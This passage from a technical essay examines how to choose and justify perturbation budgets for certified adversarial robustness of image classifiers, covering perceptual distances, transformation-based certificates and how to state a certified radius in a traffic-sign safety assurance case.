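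A ball extends equally far in opposite directions, so a nearby decision boundary on one side also limits how far the ball can extend on the other. Li, Ji and colleagues illustrate this in *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* with a classifier whose input is a single number between 0 and 1 and whose answer changes at 0.5. For the input 0.3, the largest symmetric region with a constant answer runs from 0.1 to 0.5, but an asymmetric one can run from 0 to 0.5.

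The Amoeba system gives each pixel value in an image its own lower and upper limit, and together these limits define a box of allowed inputs. It bounds each layer's output in turn, much as interval bound propagation does, then searches for the box with the largest volume in which the predicted label provably stays the same.

An asymmetric certificate describes the network more precisely than a single radius does, but it makes the conflict with true labels worse, because the search extends the box furthest in directions that the network ignores. In Tramèr and colleagues' model of overly robust features, the classifier uses only x₂, although x₁ determines the true label. An asymmetric certificate for that classifier could extend along x₁ to the edge of the input space, far past the point where the label changes.

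The remedy is to choose the region before running the proof. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this by restricting the certificate to traffic features that an attacker controls directly. The restriction is part of the theorem, so the guarantee does not cover changes in other features.

Its certified ℓ2 radii are 0.05 and 0.15. The attack it considers can change each controllable feature by up to 0.05, which can produce a total ℓ2 change of 0.19 to 0.26, so the certificates do not fully cover the attack. The choice of features also depends on what attackers can do, and someone still has to show that malicious traffic remains malicious throughout the region.

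### Distances computed by a neural network

All the methods so far measure a change in raw input values. A perceptual distance tries to measure how different two pictures look. The best-known one, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), runs both pictures through the same neural network and compares the activations inside it. If φ(x) is the list of normalised activations for picture x, the distance is

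d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses this distance to train classifiers. At each step, an attack searches the pictures within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original for one that raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier trains on that picture with the original label. The network that computes the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one, such as AlexNet.

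The table compares three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The spatial attack bends the picture slightly and the recolouring attack shifts its colours. The last column gives the share of pictures that survive all four attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1.0 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Adversarial, all four attacks (worst case) | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
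| LPIPS with AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

LPIPS training gave the best protection against the combination of the four attacks without using any of them, but it considerably reduced ordinary accuracy. It was much less effective against attacks designed for the LPIPS distance. The strongest of these, at a distance of 0.5, reduced the AlexNet version's accuracy to 9.8%.

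Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether LPIPS agrees with human vision. Participants saw an original picture and an altered one in random order, each for one second with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether they were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The share of "different" answers for each kind of attack correlated strongly with its average AlexNet LPIPS distance (r = 0.94), and more weakly with ℓ2 distance.

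This is good evidence that LPIPS tracks visibility, but premise 2 concerns the label, and nobody asked the participants what the pictures showed.

Later evidence suggests that the difference matters for LPIPS. In their *Supplementary Material*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues compared two groups of altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Attacks on an ordinary network produced the first group, which mostly looked like the originals with added noise. Attacks on an adversarially trained network produced the second, which started to look like other classes at large budgets. LPIPS could not distinguish the groups when computed with AlexNet, but could when computed with an adversarially trained network. AlexNet, the best network for predicting what people notice, was thus poor at predicting when a picture begins to change class. One weakness of the comparison is that it grouped the pictures by which network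 was attacked, not by what raters saw.

### Training that tries to follow people's labels

Addepalli and colleagues built a training method on this observation. Their aim was a classifier that resists label-preserving changes of up to 16/255 but changes its answer when the picture truly becomes something else. No panel can label pictures during training, so the method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, relies on two substitutes:

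1. Up to a budget of 12/255, train in the usual way, treating every altered picture as a member of its original class.
2. From 12/255 to 16/255, alternate between two kinds of altered picture.
3. For the label-preserving kind, run an attack that tries to fool the classifier while keeping the LPIPS distance small, and train the classifier to answer as it did on the original.
4. For the label-changing kind, run an ordinary attack, and train the classifier towards a mixture of its answer on the original and its answer on a more strongly altered version. The weight on the original falls from 1 to 0.8.

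The last step uses the classifier's prediction in place of a person's judgment, on the reasoning that people would often start to see the same class in an attack on a robust network.

The next table compares the method with adversarial weight perturbation, the strongest earlier method in the paper, on two network designs. At 8/255, Addepalli and colleagues used the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. At 16/255, they used two attacks that query the network without using its gradients, because they consider these attacks unlikely to change the true label.

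| Network and training | Unaltered | Attack at 8/255 | Query attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, weight perturbation | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10, weight perturbation | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% |

The gains are consistent, and training takes no longer than with the earlier method. It is less clear whether the classifiers follow people's labels more closely, since the accuracies use the original labels and no raters checked the pictures. When Addepalli and colleagues removed both special components of their method, accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. If many of those pictures had changed class, the classifier with the lower score may be the better one, but only human raters could judge whether they had.

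The method also starts from an assumed safe radius. Addepalli and colleagues treat labels as constant at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and their training extends this to 12/255, but people later saw new classes in some pictures at 8/255. If the classifier is already too invariant, it will still predict the original class for the strongly altered picture, so it will learn nothing from the label-changing step.

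They offer a theorem that some weight on the LPIPS term always makes the attack preserve the label. But with a large enough weight, the best attack leaves the picture nearly unchanged, so the result is almost automatic. The theorem does not show that the weight they used, 1, is large enough. Their proof also relies on the assumption that a picture with a new label must produce very different activations in a robust network, which excessive invariance can prevent.

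### Attacking the distance itself

A perceptual distance comes from a neural network, so attackers can fool it. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured this vulnerability in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. Their test uses a reference picture and two alternatives, and the distance should be smaller for the alternative that people judged closer to the reference. The attacker may change the reference by up to 4/255.

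| Network behind the distance | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% |
| DINO, robust version | 90.9% | 72.2% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32), robust version | 91.1% | 71.8% |

DINO and CLIP are large networks that turn pictures into lists of features. Adversarial training made the distances based on their features much harder to fool and also improved their agreement with people on unaltered pictures. This partly answers the objection that a learned distance only moves the problem to the network that computes it.

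This is only a partial answer, because the robust versions were trained on attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, so the measure meant to replace the pixel budget still depends on one. The training pulls the features of every picture in that ball towards those of the original, which assumes that nothing important changes inside the ball.

A distance can also be too large for a harmless change, so that the certified ball leaves out pictures it should contain. Or it can be too small for a change that alters the label, so that the ball includes pictures from another class and premise 2 fails.

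*LipSim* (2023) computes the distance with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 1, so a pixel change of a given ℓ2 length can move the distance by at most that length. This guarantees that a small edit cannot make two similar pictures appear far apart. It does not guarantee a minimum distance for an edit that turns a horse into a dog, because a Lipschitz limit only restricts how much the distance can grow. In the 2025 comparison by Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, LipSim also agreed with people considerably less often on unaltered pictures.

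### Certificates in a perceptual distance

In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) gave what they believe to be the first certificates in LPIPS distance. Their classifier learns prototypes for each class and assigns each input the class of its nearest prototype.

The basic proof uses only the triangle inequality. Suppose the nearest prototype of the predicted class is at distance a and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance b. Moving the picture by r raises a by at most r and lowers b by at most r, so the prediction cannot change while r is below (b − a)/2. With a = 0.6 and b = 1.4, the certified radius is 0.4. Voráček and Hein obtained larger radii by also using the fact that AlexNet's normalised activations are never negative and lie on spheres of known size.

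On CIFAR-10 the classifier reached 80.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 40.5% certified accuracy. The paper compares the certified figure with the LPIPS-trained network's 9.8% accuracy under attack, which makes the certificates look impressive. But an ordinary ℓ∞ attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 23% at 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

Both results can be true only if the successful attacks on certified pictures ended outside the certified LPIPS balls. AlexNet was not trained for robustness, so a small pixel change can greatly change its activations. The proof is sound for LPIPS distance, but that distance is large between some nearly identical pictures. Voráček and Hein leave open whether robustness in LPIPS distance carries over to other kinds of change.

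Replacing AlexNet with a robust network might bring those pictures back into the ball, but the certificates would then depend on the perturbation budget used to train that network. The replacement also can't be perfect, because a fully aligned distance would already solve the classification task (Tramèr et al., Lemma 4).

Recent work still uses pixel distances. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies perceptual hashing, which gives similar pictures similar short codes so that a platform can recognise known images. It uses randomized smoothing to prove that an altered query will still match within the usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). That radius is measured in ℓ2 distance, even though the hash is meant to capture perceptual similarity. The guarantee therefore covers every picture in the ball, including any whose content no longer matches the original.

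### Sets of known transformations

An engineer concerned about lighting or camera angle can set the budget as a range for each parameter of those changes, rather than as a ball. For example, the budget might allow a brightness shift between −0.3 and 0.3 or a rotation of up to 20 degrees.

Randomized smoothing can certify such a range by adding noise to the parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, the smoothed classifier draws a random amount from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel value, and returns the most frequent answer over many draws. Two successive shifts are equivalent to one shift by their sum, so the earlier proof applies, and the answer is constant for every shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p).

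With σ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples, the method can certify a brightness shift of at most 0.38. Ordinary smoothing with pixel noise of 0.25 can certify an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.95, which on a CIFAR-10 picture covers a uniform shift of only 0.017. The brightness certificate can therefore reach about 22 times as far in the direction it covers.

Real transformations complicate the proof because they introduce errors that a valid certificate also has to bound. Brightening a picture can push pixel values past 1, where they are cut off, and darkening it later does not restore them. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it by 20 degrees once, because each rotation has to estimate values between the original pixels.

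The greatest advantage is that people can come close to checking premise 2. The ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image contains up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ different 8-bit images, and no panel can look at a meaningful share of them. Brightness shifts from −0.3 to 0.3, in steps of 8/255, give only about 20 images. If people assign all 20 the same label, the label is unlikely to change between two neighbouring shifts. The advantage shrinks as more parameters are added, because four parameters with 20 settings each give 160,000 images.

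The range still depends on the task. Turning a six upside down makes it a nine, and a task that sorts pictures by brightness allows only small brightness shifts.

The certificate covers only the listed transformations, so an attacker can escape it by adding a little pixel noise. It therefore cannot support a claim of security against arbitrary pixel changes. This limitation matters much less when the concern is weather, lighting or a badly mounted camera, because the changes these cause are not chosen to evade the certificate.

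### Sets learned from examples

Many natural changes, such as moving a lamp around a room, have no simple formula. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn the set of allowed pictures from pairs that show the same scene before and after such a change. A generator network g takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and produces an altered picture. The budget allows every picture g(x, z) for which the norm of z is at most ε.

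Smoothing over z gives a certificate for everything the generator can produce within that limit. Wong and Kolter used this approach to train networks with certified robustness to common image corruptions and changes in lighting.

Here the assumption about labels depends on the training pairs. If both pictures in every pair show the same object, training should teach the generator to preserve the label, but it can still blur or replace a detail that decides the class. It may also fail to produce some real lighting conditions, which the certificate then doesn't cover. People can inspect samples from the set and discard a poor generator, but this gives only evidence about the set, not proof, because they can't inspect every z.

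### What each alternative requires

| Budget | What it assumes about labels | Is a proof available? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low percentile of ε*(x) | The human search finds nearly all label changes | Yes, any existing certificate | Hundreds or thousands of inputs to edit and rate; a small radius for sturdy inputs |
| Radius for each input | A measurement such as contrast predicts ε*(x) | Yes, with each certified radius capped at the assigned one | Ratings for many kinds of input |
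| Class costs | No input in the ball truly belongs to a costly class | Yes (Zhang and Evans) | No protection against the remaining confusions |
| Direction limits | The label is constant in the chosen region | Yes (Li and colleagues) | Someone must choose the region without relying on the network |
| LPIPS distance | A small network distance means the same label | For prototype classifiers (Voráček and Hein), not for LPIPS training | Weak protection against pixel attacks in the certified classifier |
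| Oracle-aligned training | Labels hold at small budgets, and the network's answers approximate people's beyond them | No | Raters would have to check the result |
| Known transformations | The label is constant over the parameter range, which people can largely check | Yes, if the proof bounds rounding and clipping | No cover for other changes |
| Learned sets | The generator preserves labels as its training pairs do | Yes, for pictures the generator can produce | Paired data and checks on the generator |

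## Stating the radius in an assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a particular use. It states a claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. It should also record defeaters, which are doubts or findings that would make the claim false or leave it unsupported. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building a safety case around a machine learning component. Its worked example is a traffic-sign reader for a self-driving car.

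A similar classifier, invented for this example along with its figures, receives a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, cropped around a sign, and returns a class such as "80 km/h" or "stop". On 1,000 test pictures, it has a certified accuracy of 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

### The overclaim and the defensible claim

A summary for managers might read:

> The classifier reads 60% of traffic signs correctly under any attack of size up to 0.5.

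Most of that sentence goes beyond the evidence:

- **"Correctly"** assumes that no change within the radius alters what the sign means. The certificate proves only that the output is constant.
- **"Any attack"** includes attacks on other parts of the system. In Paterson and colleagues' example, one stage finds the sign in a video frame and draws a box around it, and a second stage classifies what is in the box. A certificate for the second stage does not cover an attack that moves the box. Even a shift of one pixel usually changes the cropped picture by far more than 0.5.
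- **"Traffic signs"** should be "test pictures", unless the engineer shows that the pictures represent the signs the car will meet.
- **"Size up to 0.5"** names neither the distance nor the scale of the pixel values.

A defensible version is longer:

> For 600 of 1,000 test pictures of signs, the classifier returns the test label after any change to the cropped picture with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. These answers are correct if the test label is right and no such change alters the sign's meaning. Editors looked for an edit within this radius that would change the meaning of any of 300 randomly chosen signs and found none. The claim does not cover errors in locating the sign or changes larger than 0.5.

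If the certificates come from randomized smoothing, the claim should also give the probability that the procedure returned too large a radius.

### Label preservation as an assumption

Safety engineers often draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, context, assumptions and evidence. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds. The table sets out the sign classifier's argument in the same way.

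| Part of the argument | Entry for the sign classifier |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier is correct for every change within ℓ2 0.5, for a stated share of pictures |
| Context | Cropped pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, a fixed list of sign classes, stated lighting conditions |
| Evidence that the output is constant | The certificates |
| Assumption | No change within ℓ2 0.5 gives a sign a different true label |
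| Evidence for the assumption | A study in which people edit signs and other people read them |
| Defeater | An altered sign within the radius that people read as another class |

The assumption that perturbations within the radius don't change a sign's meaning needs separate evidence because the certificates can't support it. A better verifier might raise the certified accuracy from 60% to 65%, but that wouldn't be evidence for the assumption.

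A defeater for this classifier is easy to construct. Someone can turn an 80 sign into a 30 sign by erasing two short strokes on the left of the 8. In a small picture, the strokes might cover six pixels, or 18 colour values. In daylight, black digits might differ from their white background by 0.8 in each colour value, so the edit has an ℓ2 length of 0.8 × √18 ≈ 3.4. At dusk the difference might be only 0.1, so the same edit has a length of 0.42, which is inside the certified radius.

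If the classifier has a certificate for the dusk picture of the 80 sign, it provably assigns the label "80" to a picture that people read as 30. This failure can happen without an attacker, because a real 30 sign photographed in the same light could produce almost the same picture.

The engineer can respond by choosing a smaller radius or by limiting the claim to clearer pictures. If the digits differ from their background by at least 0.25, erasing the strokes takes a change of length 1.06, and fading them halfway takes 0.53. Both changes exceed the radius, but a different edit might still fit inside it, so the editors have to repeat their search. They need a new sample because the engineer chose the 0.25 limit to exclude an edit found in the old one.

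The limit on contrast has to apply in operation as well as in testing, because the car would still drive at dusk even if we deleted the dusk picture from the test set. The system therefore needs to measure contrast and fall back on something else when it is too low.

### A budget derived from the attacker

The certified radius also has to reach the attacker's limit if the case claims security. An engineer can derive that limit in three steps:

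1. List what the attacker can alter, such as the sign, the camera's output or the stored picture.
2. Find the largest change the attacker can make there.
3. Convert that change into the distance and scale of the certificate, at the point where the picture enters the classifier.

Suppose the attacker can alter the stored picture, but a tamper check protects everything except the lowest bit of each colour value. Each of the 3,072 values can then move by at most 1/255, so the change has an ℓ2 length of at most √3072/255 ≈ 0.22. A certificate at radius 0.5 covers every such change. If the check leaves the two lowest bits unprotected, each value can move by up to 3/255 and the length can reach 0.65, which exceeds the certified radius.

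The third step matters when the system resizes pictures. Suppose a nearby sign fills 128 × 128 pixels of the video frame, and the system averages each block of 4 × 4 pixels to make the classifier's input. Averaging divides the ℓ2 length of any change by at least four, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers changes to that part of the frame of length up to 2.0. A distant sign that fills only 32 × 32 pixels needs no averaging, so its radius in the frame stays at 0.5. An ℓ∞ radius is the same before and after averaging, because a change can move every value in a block by the full amount.

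Physical attackers are usually less restricted. The AI 100-2 taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an attack that used black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier. A sticker that covers 6 × 6 pixels of the cropped picture changes 108 colour values by up to 1 each, so the whole change has a length of up to 10.4, about 21 times the certified radius.

The same taxonomy describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, which passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. An engineer should look at incident records before deriving a budget, because real attackers may use methods that no pixel distance captures.

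### When the attacker can change the label

The sticker attacker can also change what the sign says. White tape over six pixels, well within the 36-pixel allowance, turns the daylight 80 into a 30. To be certified against every such sticker, the classifier would have to answer "80" to a sign that everyone reads as 30. Here the attacker's limit exceeds ε*(x), so no constant-output certificate can cover the threat and still support a claim of correctness, even with better training or a tighter proof.

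The engineer can narrow the claim to an attacker the certificate covers, such as one who controls only the lowest bit of each value. The case then needs a separate argument about stickers. A certificate for a restricted region might provide part of that argument, for example by covering stickers that leave the digits untouched, if people confirm that such stickers never change the reading. Certifying only against harmful confusions is less useful here, because confusing 80 with 30 is the kind of error that causes accidents.

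The rest of the argument has to come from other controls. The car could compare each reading with a map of speed limits or with other signs on the same road, and slow down when they don't match. In the design Paterson and colleagues describe, the car already combines the sign reader's output with information from other channels before it acts.

The taped sign also shows why an assurance case must define the true label. A panel looking at the picture will label it 30, while the road authority will label it 80 because that is the sign it put up. If the true label is the number visible on the sign, a classifier that answers "30" is right, but the car may still have the wrong speed limit. If the true label is the legal limit, the picture no longer contains enough information to recover it, and only a control such as the map can supply it.

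### A test plan for the assumption

Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST experiment is the precedent for testing label preservation. An engineer can adapt it to the sign classifier as follows:

1. Before the test, fix the radius, the distance, the editors' time per picture and the rule for counting votes.
2. Draw 300 signs at random from those the claim covers, with one picture of each sign.
3. Ask editors to give each sign a new meaning within the radius, using both search algorithms and an image editor that enforces the budget. They should try the most dangerous changes first, such as 80 to 30.
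4. Show the edited pictures to at least five raters who do not know the original labels and have not seen the originals.
5. Let the raters choose any sign class or "no clear class".
6. Mix in unaltered pictures, together with some edits that an earlier panel agreed had changed the label.
7. Report the results beside the certified accuracy, with the editors' methods and the time they spent.

The raters must not know the original label because it may influence what they see in an ambiguous picture. The editors need to know it, and they should want to succeed, since a half-hearted search makes the assumption look safer than it is.

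Several raters are needed because people make mistakes. A single rater who misreads 2% of pictures would report about six false label changes in 300. If five raters each make independent mistakes at that rate, the chance that at least three are wrong about any given picture is below 0.01%. However, raters may all struggle with the same blurred sign, so the report should also list pictures with split votes. The unaltered pictures help separate the effect of editing from careless rating and mistakes in the test labels.

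The results should list "no clear class" separately. Unreadable pictures do not count towards ε*(x), but a certified classifier must still answer "80" for any inside the ball, and confidently reporting a speed limit for an unreadable sign may be unsafe. A strict safety claim should count these pictures as failures too.

The next table shows how the results might look. The numbers are invented, and the statistical limits are one-sided with 95% confidence.

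| Result | Number | Upper limit for all signs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified at ℓ2 0.5 | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | Not applicable |
| New label after editing | 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| No clear class after editing | 4 of 300 | 3.0% |
| Unaltered pictures read as the test label | 98 of 100 | Not applicable |

### What no label changes in 300 signs can show

If the editing procedure changes no labels in 300 signs, the same calculation as for the low-percentile budget gives 95% confidence that it would change the labels of at most about 1% of all signs. For n signs with no label changes, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. One label change in 300 signs raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

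The signs have to be independent. If a test uses 300 video frames of only ten signs, and the frames of each sign are nearly identical, it provides about as much information as ten pictures, so the upper limit is 26% rather than 1%.

By the earlier bound c − v, at least 60% − 1% = 59% of pictures are classified correctly throughout the ball, provided the editors would have found every label change that exists. Counting unreadable pictures as failures lowers this bound to 57%.

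The 60% also has sampling error if the claim is about all the signs the car will encounter. For 95% confidence in both numbers together, the engineer can use a 97.5% limit for each. Certified accuracy is then at least 56.9% and v is at most 1.2%, so the combined figure is about 55.7%.

None of these calculations covers edits that nobody tried. In the MNIST study at 0.4, hand editing changed labels about 2.4 times as often as the automated search did. If the sign editors missed label changes at the same rate, the 1% limit would rise to about 2.4%. An engineer can check the editors by giving them signs for which another team has already found a label-changing edit, but both teams may miss the hardest edits. The engineer should therefore write in the case that "editors found no label change" and describe the search, rather than claim that "no label change exists".

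Drawing the 300 signs only from those with certificates makes better use of the editors' time. If the editors succeed on a share w of those signs, then about c(1 − w) of all pictures remain correct throughout the ball, assuming the editors missed no successful edits. For example, if they succeed on 30 of the 300, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If the same 10% were measured over all signs, the estimate c − v would be only 50%, because we would have to assume that every fragile sign was certified.

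### What the standards and guidance ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It uses "stability" for the extent to which an output stays the same when the input changes. Under clause 5.3.2, a stability test suits a domain "where the expected answer is known to be similar". This is close to premise 2, and it is a condition for using the test rather than something the test can show.

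The same clause says the developer may already know the expected output or may obtain it from a simulation or a solver. An engineer who has a simulator draw an 80 sign in different weather already knows the label. But most pictures in an ℓ2 ball do not come from a simulator, so the engineer still needs people to judge their labels.

Clause 5.2 recommends that the attributes describing the inputs "should be bounded in the robustness specification", and clause 5.3.2 requires a stability criterion to define the range of inputs and outputs. For the sign classifier, the input range is the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the output range is the list of sign classes. A radius of 50 would also be a bound, so stating a bound does not justify its size. Clause 5.1 gives the example of a picture of a car that should keep its label under rotations of up to 5 degrees, and few people would doubt the label at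 those angles. It also warns that a guarantee for one test picture does not extend to other pictures.

The standard separates noise, which should not change the output, from informative changes. But according to its note on informative changes, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which contradicts the standard's own definition of sensitivity. This is probably an editing mistake, since the earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), described sensitivity as responding when the change is informative. An engineer who cites the note should point this out. In a draft of the third part of the series, ISO/IEC define stability as invariant output "under specified perturbations on input", so someone must again specify the perturbations.

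The March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 classifies attacks and defences but sets no requirements. It describes evasion attacks on images as ones in which people still recognise the altered picture as its original class, so it too assumes premise 2. Section 2.2.1 mentions limits on "the perceptibility or size of the perturbation" without explaining how to choose them. In section 4.2.5, NIST say that the taxonomy deliberately does not cover how organisations should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and the limits of the defences.

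AMLAS comes closest to requiring a reason for the radius. Paterson and colleagues explain that engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, translate the resulting safety requirements into requirements for the machine learning component, and show that the two are equivalent. The engineers must also justify in writing that any formally proved property adequately represents the safety requirement. Under this approach, a range of pixel values around one picture has little value until someone relates it to conditions in use, such as rain or a dirty lens.

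For the sign classifier, that justification would have to explain which hazard produces changes of up to 0.5 in ℓ2 distance and why signs keep their meaning after such changes. Citing other papers that use 0.5 would not establish either point.
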